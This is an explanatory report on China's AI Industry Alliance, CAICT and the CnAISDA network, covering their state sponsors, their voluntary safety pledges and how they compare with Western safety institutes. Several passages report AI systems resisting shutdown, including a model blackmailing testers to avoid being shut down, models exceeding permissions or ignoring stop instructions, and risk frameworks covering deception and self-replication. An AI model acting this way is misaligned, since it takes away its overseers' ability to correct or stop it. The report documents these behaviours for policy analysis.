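# China's AI Industry Alliance and the China AI Safety and Development Association

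## What are AIIA and CAICT, and which parts of the Chinese state stand behind them?

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) is a Chinese consortium of companies, universities and research institutes founded in October 2017. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), runs its secretariat and helps write the safety promises that Chinese AI companies make at home. CAICT is also one of eight members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that represents China on AI safety abroad and since February 2025 has presented itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

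*《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (汪, 2025), a news item on the technology site IT Home, describes CAICT as both a member of CnAISDA and the secretariat of AIIA. It reports the July 2025 release of the 2025 Commitments Framework, a set of seven voluntary AI safety pledges that CnAISDA's members launched and that built on earlier pledges by AIIA. CAICT, in both roles, was to put the pledges into practice with the companies that signed. None of the three bodies is a regulator, and the weight of their documents depends a good deal on the ministries behind them.

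### A consortium with ministries behind it

Lin Nianxiu, a deputy director of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, spoke at AIIA's inauguration on 13 October 2017. Cheng (2017), in *China calls for AI alliance*, reported that several ministries and commissions backed the new body, that CAICT and similar institutes would lead it, and that more than 240 companies and institutes had joined. Cheng's account does not mention safety, and in it Lin said that companies and institutes urgently needed to unite "to optimize the whole industry chain".

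Accounts of who led AIIA's founding differ a little. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold 2021), a study for a research center at Georgetown University, lists four state bodies at the head of the founding group: NDRC, MIIT, the Ministry of Science and Technology, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content. New America's *Translation* (2019) puts CAICT at the head, based on AIIA's website. Both accounts can be true if the ministries gave political backing and CAICT did the organizing, which is roughly how Cheng described it at the time.

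Luong and Arnold also analyzed AIIA's membership list as of March 2020. Of 567 named members, 511 were companies, 31 were academic institutions and 21 were government entities. AIIA has three tiers, and the state's share was larger in the higher ones. State-owned enterprises and government bodies made up 9 percent of the 350 ordinary members, 19 percent of the 189 board members and nearly half of the 28 vice-chairs. China Mobile and China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation were vice-chairs, as were Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. Formally, the alliance is "driven by the market and dominated by companies". Luong and Arnold thought it reasonable to assume that AIIA's activities may follow the government's priorities where these diverge from industry's.

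AIIA has also helped distribute public money. It runs national competitions whose finalists typically receive venture capital, tax benefits and research subsidies. The start-up iDeepWise won the 2018 contest in medical AI and received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and 20 million yuan of investment from a state-backed fund. Such sums could be decisive for a young company, though they are small for Alibaba. The evidence is several years old, but if the practice continues, smaller members have a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the alliance, whatever it asks of them on safety.

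By February 2026 AIIA had 1,439 member organizations and 45 working groups, according to *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work. The newer groups cover areas such as agriculture and smart ports, so most members probably do not develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. For comparison, 22 companies had signed AIIA's safety pledges by January 2026.

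*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes AIIA as a consortium "guided by MIIT". For example, at the February 2026 meeting, an official from MIIT's science and technology department set out the ministry's priorities and called on the alliance to help with them. Wang Jiangping, a former MIIT vice minister, attended as chair of AIIA's strategic committee.

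### CAICT as author and secretariat

CAICT works on much more than AI. In its Connectivity Standards Alliance profile, *China Academy of Information and Communication Technology*, the institute lists work on mobile networks, the industrial internet, connected vehicles and cybersecurity, and support for national strategy, policy, testing and certification. It also supplies the figures China uses to measure its AI industry. China Daily (2026) cited CAICT's count of more than 6,600 Chinese AI companies in June 2026, or 15 percent of the world total.

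Much of the AI safety work published under AIIA's name is CAICT's. CAICT writes in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, that it drafted and released the 2024 Commitments, AIIA's six voluntary pledges of December 2024, through the alliance. It also worked through AIIA on the AI Safety Benchmark, a test suite for large models that it started with more than 30 organizations. The benchmark combines over 20 methods of attack, such as planting hostile instructions in a prompt, with more than a million test items. These items cover prohibited content, data security and social ethics, and a 2025 revision added frontier risks. CAICT says the tests are partly meant to help companies stay within compliance limits, so the benchmark serves existing Chinese rules as well as any wider safety aims.

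The two bodies also share staff. Naying Hu, a CAICT official, heads the governance group in AIIA's safety committee, according to the AI Standards Hub profile *Naying Hu*. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls the alliance "a part of CAICT". That fits poorly with the alliance's separate leadership and more than a thousand member organizations, but it fairly describes who does the drafting.

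CAICT and AIIA also shared a leader for a time. In July 2025, Yu Xiaohui was president of CAICT and secretary-general of AIIA, and he led the presentation of the 2025 Commitments Framework in Shanghai. *中国信通院院长余晓晖：从单点技术应用向全链条生态融合是亚太地区数智化发展的趋势* (刘 and 淡, 2026) still identified him as CAICT's president on 24 July 2026. His appointment as a vice minister of MIIT, the ministry that guides both bodies, was reported on 20 September. *余晓晖任工业和信息化部副部长* (央广网, 2026), a notice on China National Radio's website, lists the CAICT presidency as a former post. The notice names no successor and does not mention AIIA, so it is unclear whether he is still secretary-general there.

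### The joint pledge of 2019

CAICT published a framework for AI security in 2018. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out that today's international AI safety community had not yet formed at that time. AIIA made its first attempt at self-regulation on 31 May 2019, when it released a draft "joint pledge" that members and the public could comment on until the end of June.

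Under the draft's 18 articles, members would respect human dignity, avoid bias, protect privacy and make clear who is responsible at each stage from research to operation. They would evaluate the risks of their systems throughout the life cycle and make sure people could supervise them and take them over promptly. They would also carry out ethics reviews and "progressively build" ways for the industry to supervise itself. In Article 6, the most ambitious, members would promise to make the logic and decisions of algorithms explainable, predictable and traceable. Developers of large neural networks still cannot do this, and CAICT's 2026 report describes the opacity of such models as one of the main unsolved problems.

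The draft sets no risk threshold, deadline, reporting duty or penalty. Article 15 commits signatories to obey the law, which they already had to do, and Article 18 leaves the interpretation of the pledge to AIIA. New America published its translation while the comment period was still open, and its editors could not tell whether all members would sign a final version. CAICT's 2026 account of company self-regulation starts in December 2024 and omits the 2019 draft, so neither source shows what happened to it.

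### One word for safety and security

Article 5 of the pledge is headed 安全可控, which New America translated as "secure/safe and controllable". The translation gives both "secure" and "safe" because 安全 (*anquan*) means both "security" and "safety". The Chinese terms for national security, cybersecurity and AI safety all use this word.

Translating the word as "secure" suggests the article is about defending systems against attackers, while "safe" suggests it is about keeping machines under human direction. The article supports both readings, since it calls for "anti-tampering capabilities" and for human takeover to avoid "loss of system control". Using "secure" would obscure an early reference to loss of control, but "safe" would make a Chinese industry text from 2019 sound closer to Western writing on AI risk than it was. The official English version of the 2025 Commitments Framework avoids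 the choice by translating the single Chinese word as "security and safety".

The word 安全 also has political weight. DigiChina notes that balancing security and development is one of Xi Jinping's core messages. The Global AI Governance Initiative, the government's 2023 statement of principles, also pairs the two. Its Chinese text, reprinted in UNCTAD's *Contribution by China* (2025), calls for giving equal weight to development and 安全.

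### What MIIT, CAC and NDRC want

MIIT promotes AI mainly for use in manufacturing. SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization*, an account of AIIA's April 2026 meeting, lists the ministry's five priorities: industrial applications, computing power and models, the industrial ecosystem, safety governance, and international cooperation. In February the ministry's list had four items, the last of which included new security tools and stronger industry self-regulation. MIIT thus asks for voluntary pledges as one part of a program for growth. In his first days as vice minister, Yu likewise called for faster use of AI in telecommunications networks and more computing capacity, as 周 (2026) reported in *工业和信息化部：加快信息通信网络和行业智能化升级*.

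Besides AIIA and CAICT, MIIT oversees the China Center for Information Industry Development, another member of CnAISDA. MIIT also has an AI standards committee, MIIT/TC1, with more than 1,000 member organizations. By April 2026 the committee had issued 23 standards and was preparing 261 more. Its secretary-general, Wei Kai, presented AIIA's annual report in February 2026.

CAC is concerned with what AI systems show the public. Singer and colleagues review the rules on recommendation algorithms (2021), deepfakes (2022) and generative AI (2023), and find that the early priority was "content security", meaning that outputs should not disturb the information environment that the Communist Party manages. The 2023 rules require providers to assess their systems mainly for politically sensitive content, although the final version was softer than the draft and gave development equal weight. CAC has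 since run enforcement campaigns against the misuse of AI and drafted rules for AI companions. It was among the state bodies behind AIIA's founding, but it does not exercise its power over companies through the alliance. A company must complete a security assessment and a filing before launching a new chatbot, whereas MIIT, working through AIIA, mostly offers encouragement.

NDRC plans the overall economy, and its interest in AI is growth and coordination across industries. Its role in AI governance has increased. Singer and colleagues think it may be the agency that supported CnAISDA, but they could not confirm this. The head of an NDRC innovation center spoke at CnAISDA's session in Shanghai in July 2025, which is consistent with their guess.

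### Laws, standards, guidance and pledges

These bodies produce documents that look alike in translation but differ greatly in legal force. A law or regulation, such as the 2023 rules on generative AI, binds every company within its scope, and the state can punish violations. A standard sets a technical requirement or a testing method. In China, a standard is legally binding on its own only if the state makes it mandatory, though regulators and customers may expect companies to follow voluntary standards anyway.

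Guidance is advice from an official body. One example is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which comes from TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, summarizes it as principles and safety guidelines. A voluntary pledge has even less legal force, since it covers only those who sign and rests on their reputation. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* describes the 2024 Commitments as industry self-regulation.

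| Body | Type | Sponsor | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIIA | Industry consortium | MIIT guides it; CAICT runs the secretariat | 2024 Commitments, technical specifications |
| CAICT | State research institute | MIIT | Policy research, testing, AI Safety Benchmark |
| CnAISDA | Network of eight existing institutions | Government support, lead agency unconfirmed | Representation abroad, 2025 Commitments Framework |
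| MIIT/TC1 | Standards committee | MIIT | AI standards for industry |
| TC260 | National standards committee | National standards system | Cybersecurity standards, AI Safety Governance Framework |

The content of pledges and early drafts can later become part of formal standards. At the April 2026 meeting, a vice-chair of CCSA TC602, a committee that prepares drafts for later standards, described a process that would link the committee with AIIA and MIIT/TC1 so that mature drafts could become formal industry standards. CAICT is already leading work on one such standard, on how organizations should manage AI risk, which covers much of the same material as the first pledge in the 2025 Commitments Framework.

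### What an AI safety institute is

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that works to reduce the risks of AI, in some cases catastrophic risks in particular. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Both test advanced models from companies in their countries, for example to see whether the models could help with biological or cyber attacks. They also deal with counterparts abroad and do research, including on "safety cases", which are a developer's structured arguments that its system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The British institute began with about £50 million a year and grew to over 100 staff.

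Ten jurisdictions had such an institute by February 2025. Canada, France and India divided the work among existing organizations instead of building a single new agency, and China did the same. The two original institutes changed their names in 2025. The British one replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. The British change is hard to show in Chinese, because both words are usually translated as 安全, so CAICT's 2026 report gives the new name in English.

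Like these institutes, CAICT tests AI models. According to Singer and colleagues, testing by CAICT and other CnAISDA members covers topics ranging from dangerous chemistry to content that the government considers harmful, though the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. But CAICT is an industry ministry's research arm and has a much broader job. Until CnAISDA appeared, no Chinese body was clearly the national counterpart of the institutes in London and Washington.

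## How did CnAISDA come about, and what does it do?

Eight Chinese universities, laboratories and state think tanks launched CnAISDA in Paris on 11 February 2025, fifteen months after Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes. The eight remain separate institutions, and individual members do most of the technical work that outsiders associate with CnAISDA.

### From Bletchley to Paris

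China took part in the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where the foreign institutes began. A vice minister of science and technology led a delegation of academics, and China signed the resulting declaration. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network" of research on frontier AI safety.

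According to DigiChina, Chinese representatives attended the next summit in Seoul in May 2024, but China was not among the countries that agreed there to link their institutes. The resulting network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Some Chinese experts joined parts of the meeting as individuals.

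The reason for China's absence is still unclear. Observers at the time wondered whether Chinese bureaucracy had moved too slowly, whether the organizers wanted only like-minded partners, or whether Chinese officials feared announcing an institute and then not being invited. Geopolitechs, a technology policy newsletter whose writer attended the Paris summit, reported that the Chinese delegation suspected China had been excluded. The delegation believed the Biden administration had used the network to standardize model testing within the West.

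Inside China, the idea of a national institute became public in June 2024, when several Chinese panelists at a Beijing AI conference welcomed it. A month later the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a leadership meeting that sets economic and social policy for the next five years, adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The party listed this goal alongside public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity, and its official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations. Singer and colleagues point out that the decision did not necessarily call for an institute. Since CnAISDA supervises nobody, its founders seem to have used the decision as an opportunity rather than followed an order to create the association.

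Several groups wanted the role. One institute appeared in Shanghai in July 2024, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) followed in September. There were also websites that purported to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who directs Beijing-AISI, had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In September, a slide in his speech at the United Nations mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". This is a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name, but neither Beijing-AISI nor the Shanghai institute joined CnAISDA.

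CnAISDA launched at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), published by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, reports that the institute's dean, Xue Lan, introduced CnAISDA as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative. Wei Liang, a vice president of CAICT, told the audience about AIIA's company pledges and AI Safety Benchmark, so AIIA's work was part of what China presented abroad from the day CnAISDA launched.

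### Eight institutions with a base at Tsinghua

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, sorts the founding members into three kinds:

- **Universities and research institutes:** Tsinghua University, Peking University, and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- **State-backed laboratories:** the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.
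- **Government think tanks:** CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development.

Unlike the others, the last of these has little history in AI safety and mostly provides research and support services for industry, including the semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to handle coordination, or to speak for development among members who care more about safety.

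CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, where most of its best-known figures are also based. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, heads the university's AI college. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, runs a Tsinghua center on international security and has been CnAISDA's main public voice, although its website did not list her. Wei Kai of CAICT and Zeng Yi are also among the leaders. At the launch, the website named ten experts but no director.

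Analysts have offered three explanations for why China built a network instead of a single agency. Singer and colleagues argue that a single institute would have forced the government to choose among bodies with competing claims, which the rival bids of 2024 make plausible. Geopolitechs argued in early 2025 that Chinese research institutions had no unified leadership on AI safety and that the government had perhaps not decided what it wanted. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the Asia Society, sees the network as typical of how Beijing governs. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, he notes that Beijing also relies on overlapping institutions in semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology. These explanations are compatible, and all are inferred from the outcome.

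CnAISDA's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts development before safety and ends in "research network". The English name puts safety first, drops "research" and replaces "network" with "association". These differences may mean little, because the founders had apparently not settled on an English name. Fu Ying wrote "Network" in her English article about the launch, and the Tsinghua account has both "Development and Safety" and "Safety and Development" on the same page. Singer and colleagues, however, think the founders may have wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. "Association" may also have been a way to avoid confusion with the international network that China was not in.

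### The six proposals

At the launch CnAISDA presented a short document on international cooperation, which Singer and colleagues reprint in English and Chinese. It contains six proposals:

1. Build a global framework for AI safety with the United Nations as the central platform and AI safety institutes in an active role.
2. Cooperate against misuse, including disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organized crime.
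3. Prevent severe risks by agreeing on red lines, setting early-warning thresholds and investing more in safety research.
4. Share information on standards, regulation and technology among researchers, companies and governments.
5. Work together on technical safeguards, for example through research networks, expert panels and the exchange of testing tools.
6. Help developing countries govern AI, with support for infrastructure, testing platforms and policy exchange.

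The early-warning proposal is the most striking. The English text proposes thresholds for AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". These are levels of dangerous capability, fixed in advance, that trigger a response once a model reaches them. The Chinese text is weaker, calling for early warning (预警) about such systems without mentioning thresholds. Neither version specifies a level or who would measure it, but both refer to existential risk. When France and India announced their own bodies a month earlier, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to keep under control.

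The proposal solved a diplomatic problem by pairing the United Nations with safety institutes. China has traditionally preferred to discuss AI governance at the UN, but the technical exchange on frontier models was among the institutes. The proposal keeps the UN at the center, while the institutes discuss common risks and share good practice alongside it. At the launch, Duncan Cass-Beggs, who runs a program on global AI risks at a Canadian think tank, gave a practical argument for such a division. He said that managing extreme risks such as loss of control depends on coordination among the few countries that have the technology, while countries can deal with deepfakes mostly through their own laws.

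The same proposal aims to curb the "proliferation and operation of dangerous models". This is in tension with the Chinese practice of publishing model weights, the trained parameters that let anyone download and run a model. In an article in the South China Morning Post, Fu Ying defended open models against warnings by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that releasing ever more powerful ones could lead to catastrophe. She granted that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that openness also makes problems easier to find. The document does not specify how anyone would curb a dangerous model after its release, and none of the six proposals imposes a duty on Chinese developers.

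### Next to the British institute

The British institute is a government body with its own staff and budget. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts its government funding at £360 million and reports that its American counterpart will receive about $10 million this year. CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget when Singer and colleagues studied it in June 2025, and AI Frontiers reported the same that autumn. CnAISDA's website had no Chinese version. Geopolitechs described the association as a loose network with no secretariat or executive body.

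CnAISDA and the British institute differ just as much in testing. CnAISDA does not test models itself. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave the British institute access to Mythos, a model it had withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in global networks. No other government body outside the United States got access, and the institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. CnAISDA's legal standing is also less clear than the institute's. DigiChina found no clear sign that CnAISDA was a government office, although some of its members are under ministries and the state supervises all of them.

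### Testing by the members, and by an institute outside

Several members do test models, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone furthest. In July 2025 it published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, written with Concordia AI. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that month's World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, the framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, deception, self-replication, and collusion between systems.

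The framework sets early-warning indicators for these dangers and, beyond them, red lines. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a developer would predict a model's capabilities from how performance grows with scale, then assess the model before release and keep monitoring it afterwards. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development or release. The laboratory and its partners also evaluated 18 leading Chinese and foreign models against these red lines. AI Frontiers reports that they used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, and that the risks they tested for and their methods had moved closer to those of British and American evaluators.

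This comes close to the thresholds that CnAISDA proposed in Paris, but the idea did not originate with CnAISDA. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, suggested warning lines and red lines at WAIC in July 2024, seven months before CnAISDA existed. The laboratory also has limits as a national tester. It builds frontier models itself, so it would be judging competitors. Triolo found little public evidence that it can legally demand unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval.

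CAICT also runs evaluations in its own name. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a new round that Chinese companies could register for.

Beijing-AISI, which lost out in 2024, has built its own international channel. It co-organizes a safety program at the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organization. The World Internet Conference (2026) held a symposium in March, chaired by Zeng Yi, where more than 50 experts discussed the outline of a report. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge jointly led the finished report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which came out in November. Its contributors include Wei Kai and Xue Lan, so people from CnAISDA's circle also work through an outside body.

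The report treats catastrophic and existential risk as one of five risk areas, and defines it mainly as loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. It says the conditions that could trigger such a disaster are still poorly understood. Where the damage could be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls on developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release, set thresholds in advance and keep a way to shut systems down. It also cites Beijing-AISI's own test suite as evidence that some models exceed their permissions or ignore human instructions to stop. The report states that it does not represent any country's position, and it adds nothing to CnAISDA's official record.

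### How firmly does the government stand behind it?

At first the only evidence of government backing came from people and institutions close to CnAISDA. Fu Ying wrote in February 2025 that it was "established with government support", and the Tsinghua account of the launch included the same claim. Fu is well connected, but she had left office. Concordia AI noted at the time that the government had not yet publicly endorsed CnAISDA.

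In July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who directs an innovation center at NDRC, told an audience at WAIC that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, no official had confirmed this publicly before. His statement establishes that the government approves of CnAISDA, but not which ministry it answers to or how far it may speak for the state. Huo also heads a center under NDRC, not the commission itself.

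### Activities since the launch

Huo was speaking at a three-hour plenary that CnAISDA organized at WAIC. The plenary was CnAISDA's first major public activity since Paris and the first main session at WAIC to be explicitly about safety. Bengio, Yao and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton took part. Yu Xiaohui, then president of CAICT, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. The 2025 Commitments Framework, the most concrete result of the day, was also released at the session.

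A year later, on 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening dialogue on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, again during WAIC. More than 70 people took part, according to the Tsinghua institute's account, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao named misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion" as the three main risks. Other speakers presented safety benchmarks and a model for grading how mature an organization's safety work is. The participants also discussed what role AI safety institutions should have.

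It is unclear from the account whether any of the foreign guests came from a safety institute, and it mentions no agreement or joint test. The British and Australian institutes are an example of closer cooperation. In a May 2026 memorandum, the two countries agreed to share information on AI capabilities and risks and to do joint research (Australian Government, 2026).

American restrictions make this kind of cooperation harder for one CnAISDA member, BAAI. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars organizations under US jurisdiction from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The list does not forbid non-commercial contact, so an American researcher can still talk to BAAI's staff at a workshop. A joint test is riskier because it may involve handing over software or technical know-how, and AI Frontiers notes that the exact limits are unclear for a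 subject like AI. Americans may therefore avoid even legal contact out of caution. Other countries are freer to cooperate, and Singapore has already worked with BAAI on red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

After President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up an official AI dialogue, as Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue* reported. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, expected NDRC or the foreign ministry to lead the Chinese side. If that forecast is right, ministries would handle the talks that matter most to both countries, and CnAISDA's experts would at most advise.

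### Catastrophic risk or a seat in the talks?

Some observers take CnAISDA as a sign that influential people in China are worried about catastrophic risk. Others see it mainly as a way for China to join talks that had started without it. Singer and colleagues think both views are partly right, because the founders' concern is genuine, while the party's support probably comes mostly from a wish to take part in global governance.

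There is good evidence that the founders' concern is sincere. Yao told a largely Chinese audience at WAIC in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue and Yao both signed a scientific article that warned of an irreversible loss of human control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes remarks from April 2026 in which Zeng said that there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. Much of this evidence predates CnAISDA, so it is hard to argue that they adopted the position for diplomacy.

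CnAISDA's activities fit the diplomatic reading better. Its founders launched it abroad, gave it an English website and described its task as representing China, and its main events have been meetings with foreign guests. AI Frontiers argues that if CnAISDA took on more work at home, that would be stronger evidence that China's leaders care about frontier risks. Its work at home had changed little by July 2026. Xi Jinping called that month for measures "to forestall loss of control", but his speech is weak evidence of CnAISDA's influence, because a Chinese expert committee chaired by Xue had already asked in 2021 that AI always remain under human control.

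Visitors to WAIC 2026 came away with different impressions. Triolo saw a maturing network of institutions that could become an important partner for foreign evaluators. Alvin Wang Graylin, also of the Asia Society, spoke with people at AI companies and close to the regulators, and heard that the companies generally treat safety as a compliance issue. He found that loss of control was largely absent from the companies' priorities, though it was gaining attention at some of the safety institutions.

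## How did AIIA's company commitments become CnAISDA's?

On 26 July 2025, CAICT reissued AIIA's six pledges of December 2024 as the 2025 Commitments Framework, in the name of CnAISDA's members. CAICT left five of the six almost unchanged, rewrote the one on frontier research and added a seventh on international cooperation.

### The first 17 companies

AIIA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists the first 17 signatories at the end. Six are from big technology groups: Alibaba, Ant, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Volcano Engine, which is ByteDance's cloud business. Four are start-ups that build large language models (DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI), and four are AI companies from before the chatbot boom (SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and 4Paradigm). The other three are the security company 360, the state telecoms operator China Mobile and the AI arm of China Telecom. Some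 names are hard to recognize in the English list, which has DeepSeek as "Beijing DeepQuest" and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu".

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that most companies making powerful generative models had signed either these pledges or the Seoul commitments, which companies from several countries made in May 2024. Moonshot, whose reasoning model Singer counted as a competitor to OpenAI's o1, was one exception. It did not sign in December 2024 and was not among the five companies that joined by July 2025.

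### What changed in July 2025

| Pledge | What companies promised in December 2024 | Change in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk management | Name a safety leader, form a specialist team, set "risk baselines", take appropriate measures when releasing open-source models | None of substance |
| 2. Testing | Have experts attack each model before its release or update; test reliability in fields such as healthcare, finance and law | None of substance |
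| 3. Data | Detect poisoned training data, encrypt business data, stop models from leaking private information | None of substance |
| 4. Infrastructure | Monitor hardware and software, run penetration tests, prepare for incidents | None of substance |
| 5. Transparency | Disclose safety measures and each model's capabilities, limits and risks | None of substance |
| 6. Frontier research | Assess risks such as bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots; share the findings | Assess and prevent misuse in high-risk settings; no mention of agents, robots or uncontrollable elements |
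| 7. Cooperation | No such pledge | Join international safety dialogues, share good practice, teach AI skills |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* calls the new wording on misuse a possible reference to catastrophic misuse, and Yu Xiaohui's warning about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons at the same session supports that reading. But the framework does not define the frontier risks it refers to, as Concordia AI pointed out, so a company could probably satisfy the pledge by working on deepfake fraud.

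In the revised pledge, companies no longer commit to looking for "uncontrollable elements," which looks like a step back on loss of control. CAICT's researchers were still following the danger, however. In January 2026, CAICT's report on safety governance described an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 runs, and another in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail testers to avoid shutdown in up to 84 percent of runs. The report treats such behavior as a problem of controllability.

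It also became less clear who was making the promises. In 2024 "we" meant the companies that had signed, but in 2025 it meant CnAISDA's members, none of which is a company. According to CAICT's announcement, Yu presented the framework together with representatives of Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The announcement refers to "signing companies" (签署企业) but names none. It is therefore uncertain whether a company that signed in 2024 has also accepted the pledge on international cooperation. That pledge is easy to keep in any case, since taking part in a conference and running a training course would largely fulfil it.

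CnAISDA's name mainly helped CAICT present the pledges abroad. According to the announcement, foreign participants at WAIC thought highly of China's work on company commitments. But AIIA had a foreign audience in mind from the start. The 2024 English preamble already referred to earning "the trust of the global community". The 2025 Chinese preamble refers only to society's trust (社会信任), which the English version translates as the trust of the international community.

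### What the Seoul commitments require

Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments. According to *AI safety institutes form network* (Hemmadi, 2024), they agreed to assess their frontier models for potential harms, to set thresholds at which the risks become "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot mitigate those risks. They also promised to publish how they would measure the risks (ETCentric, *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*). Publication lets outsiders compare a model's test results with a limit the company announced beforehand.

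Neither Chinese text contains published thresholds or a promise to hold back a dangerous model. The nearest equivalent is the "risk baseline" in the pledge on risk management. The official English version calls for "realistic" baselines, and the Chinese for baselines that meet practical needs (符合实际需求). Each company chooses its own baseline and may keep it private, and the pledge sets no consequence for missing it. Under the 2024 text, a company could find a severe danger in testing, release the model anyway and still claim to have complied, as long as it had a process for dealing with risks. The 2025 wording on preventing misuse makes such a release harder to defend but still sets no point at which a company must stop.

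Singer points out that the Chinese pledges go further than the Seoul commitments in other areas, with fuller requirements for data and infrastructure security and a specific line on open-source models. Singer also concludes from shared wording that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one directly. If so, AIIA left out the red lines on purpose. Singer suggests that Beijing wanted AI to lift the economy and did not want to look restrictive so soon after its crackdown on technology companies. This is a reasonable guess about Beijing's motives.

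CAICT's 2026 report is mixed on thresholds. It describes the Seoul commitments as a promise to complete specified tests before release and does not mention the promise to hold a model back. But elsewhere it advises developers to decide in advance how much frontier risk they will accept, and to let that decision shape their business plans. Its example is OpenAI, which allows a model to be released only up to a certain level of risk. For everyday matters such as personal data and prohibited content, it cites Alibaba.

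### Signatures, disclosures and checks

According to Concordia AI, five companies later joined the original 17: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of the five is known mainly for building frontier models, so their joining did little to extend the pledges to the most capable systems.

Sources disagree about which text these five signed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* says they signed the updated version, but CAICT records all 22 companies under the 2024 Commitments and gives no separate figure for the 2025 Commitments Framework. CAICT's account is safer to rely on because CAICT keeps the list.

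In March 2025, CAICT began collecting examples of how companies carry out the pledges. In July, 18 companies disclosed their practices, and CAICT and AIIA published them on a joint website as 43 items grouped under the six original pledges. The items cover how companies organize their safety teams, manage risk, set baselines, conduct red-teaming and respond to emergencies. Concordia AI found the summaries fairly generic, with little detail about individual companies. They show what kind of red-teaming is common in the industry, but not how Alibaba tested a particular model or what would have made it delay a release.

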